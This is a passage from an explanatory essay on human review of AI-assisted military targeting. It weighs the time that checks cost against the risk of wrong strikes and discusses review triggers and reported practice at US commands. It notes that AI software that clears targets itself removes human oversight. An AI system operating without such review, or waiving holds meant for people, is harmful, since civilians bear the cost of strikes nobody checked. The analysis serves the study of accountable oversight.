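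DiNapoli argues that people can stay in control of software without reviewing everything it does, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. But a conductor hears a wrong note at once, while a commander may never find out that a strike hit the wrong target, such as a truck carrying pipes. This kind of supervision therefore works only if somebody regularly checks what the software hit.

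Testing and human checks also do different jobs, although they compete for money and staff. A test can show that three files in 100 are wrong, but someone still has to identify the wrong ones.

### Targets that will not wait

The military objection is that every added check loses targets. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war against a major power to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that can shoot back. If AI flags 1,000 objects at once in satellite images of a wide area, and ten analysts divide them up and spend two minutes on each, the review takes 200 minutes. By then the last object may have moved or fired. They argue that reviewing everything in the same way is too slow in some circumstances.

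Triggers shorten the queue. If only 150 of the 1,000 objects need a person in the middle of the chain, the last one waits 30 minutes, which is still too long for some launchers.

How long a human check takes matters more than whether there is one. Suppose launchers stay parked for 30 minutes on average and leave at random times. Suppose also that 81 of 100 proposed targets are launchers, as in the earlier example of four links at 95 percent. A two-minute check on every proposal, with no queue, would lose about five of the 81. If it caught half of the 19 wrong targets, it would prevent nine or ten bad strikes. A 40-minute check that caught all 19 would lose about 60 launchers. Some of the lost launchers would turn up again, whereas nobody can undo a strike on a bus. A commander facing launchers aimed at a city might accept the two-minute check but refuse the 40-minute one.

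A short check on a vehicle has to cover less than a check on a building. An analyst could watch the last minute of raw video and judge whether it shows the same vehicle and whether the load is still visible. The useful triggers are a gap in the track and conflicting sensor readings, since the age of a database entry hardly matters for a truck that appeared this morning.

The objection is much weaker for buildings, but people have raised it about targeting in general. According to Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties*, critics of the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm said that US forces already built the law of war into their planning and that further review made them less effective. The plan added civilian mapping and more detailed planning. Shortly after the Iran war began, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that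 interfere with winning (The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*).

Review takes staff time and can delay a strike, as these critics say. But in the weeks before a planned war, a command can review the buildings it intends to strike on the first day. The strongest argument for haste is that new targets keep arriving once the war starts. For those, a command can rank the files awaiting review by military importance and check the top ones first.

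### What militaries have tried

Militaries have long set criteria beforehand, in defences such as C-RAM, and had officers give final approval. They also have some experience with checks in the middle of the chain. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) reports that in recent years US forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources, on teams that advised about the civilian surroundings, and on confirming before approval that a target was lawful. These checks depended on staff whom commanders could cut, as the Pentagon later did.

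There is also a precedent for a fixed rule in software. AFATDS, the Army's artillery software, can check whether a planned strike breaks restrictions meant to protect troops, civilians and religious sites. Leaders typically still verify the result with other staff. Lowrance and colleagues think this is probably because leaders doubt that the system has the latest information. The same doubt applies to the old-data trigger, which relies on the dates in the file being right.

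The newer proposals are mostly untested. Lowrance and colleagues list experiments with their controller as future work. The Danish toolkit came out of surveys, interviews and workshops, and according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project has moved on to publicizing it. Davidovic reports no trials of her recommendations. The Air Force's DASH trials test people and software together, as she advises, but the Air Force has published no results on a hold that an agent can't waive.

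Central Command may be the closest to testing the check described here in practice. In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the command had tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new process resembles this check if the software finds doubtful files and an analyst has to resolve them. But if the software clears the files itself, the command has automated the step at which a person might have noticed the school.
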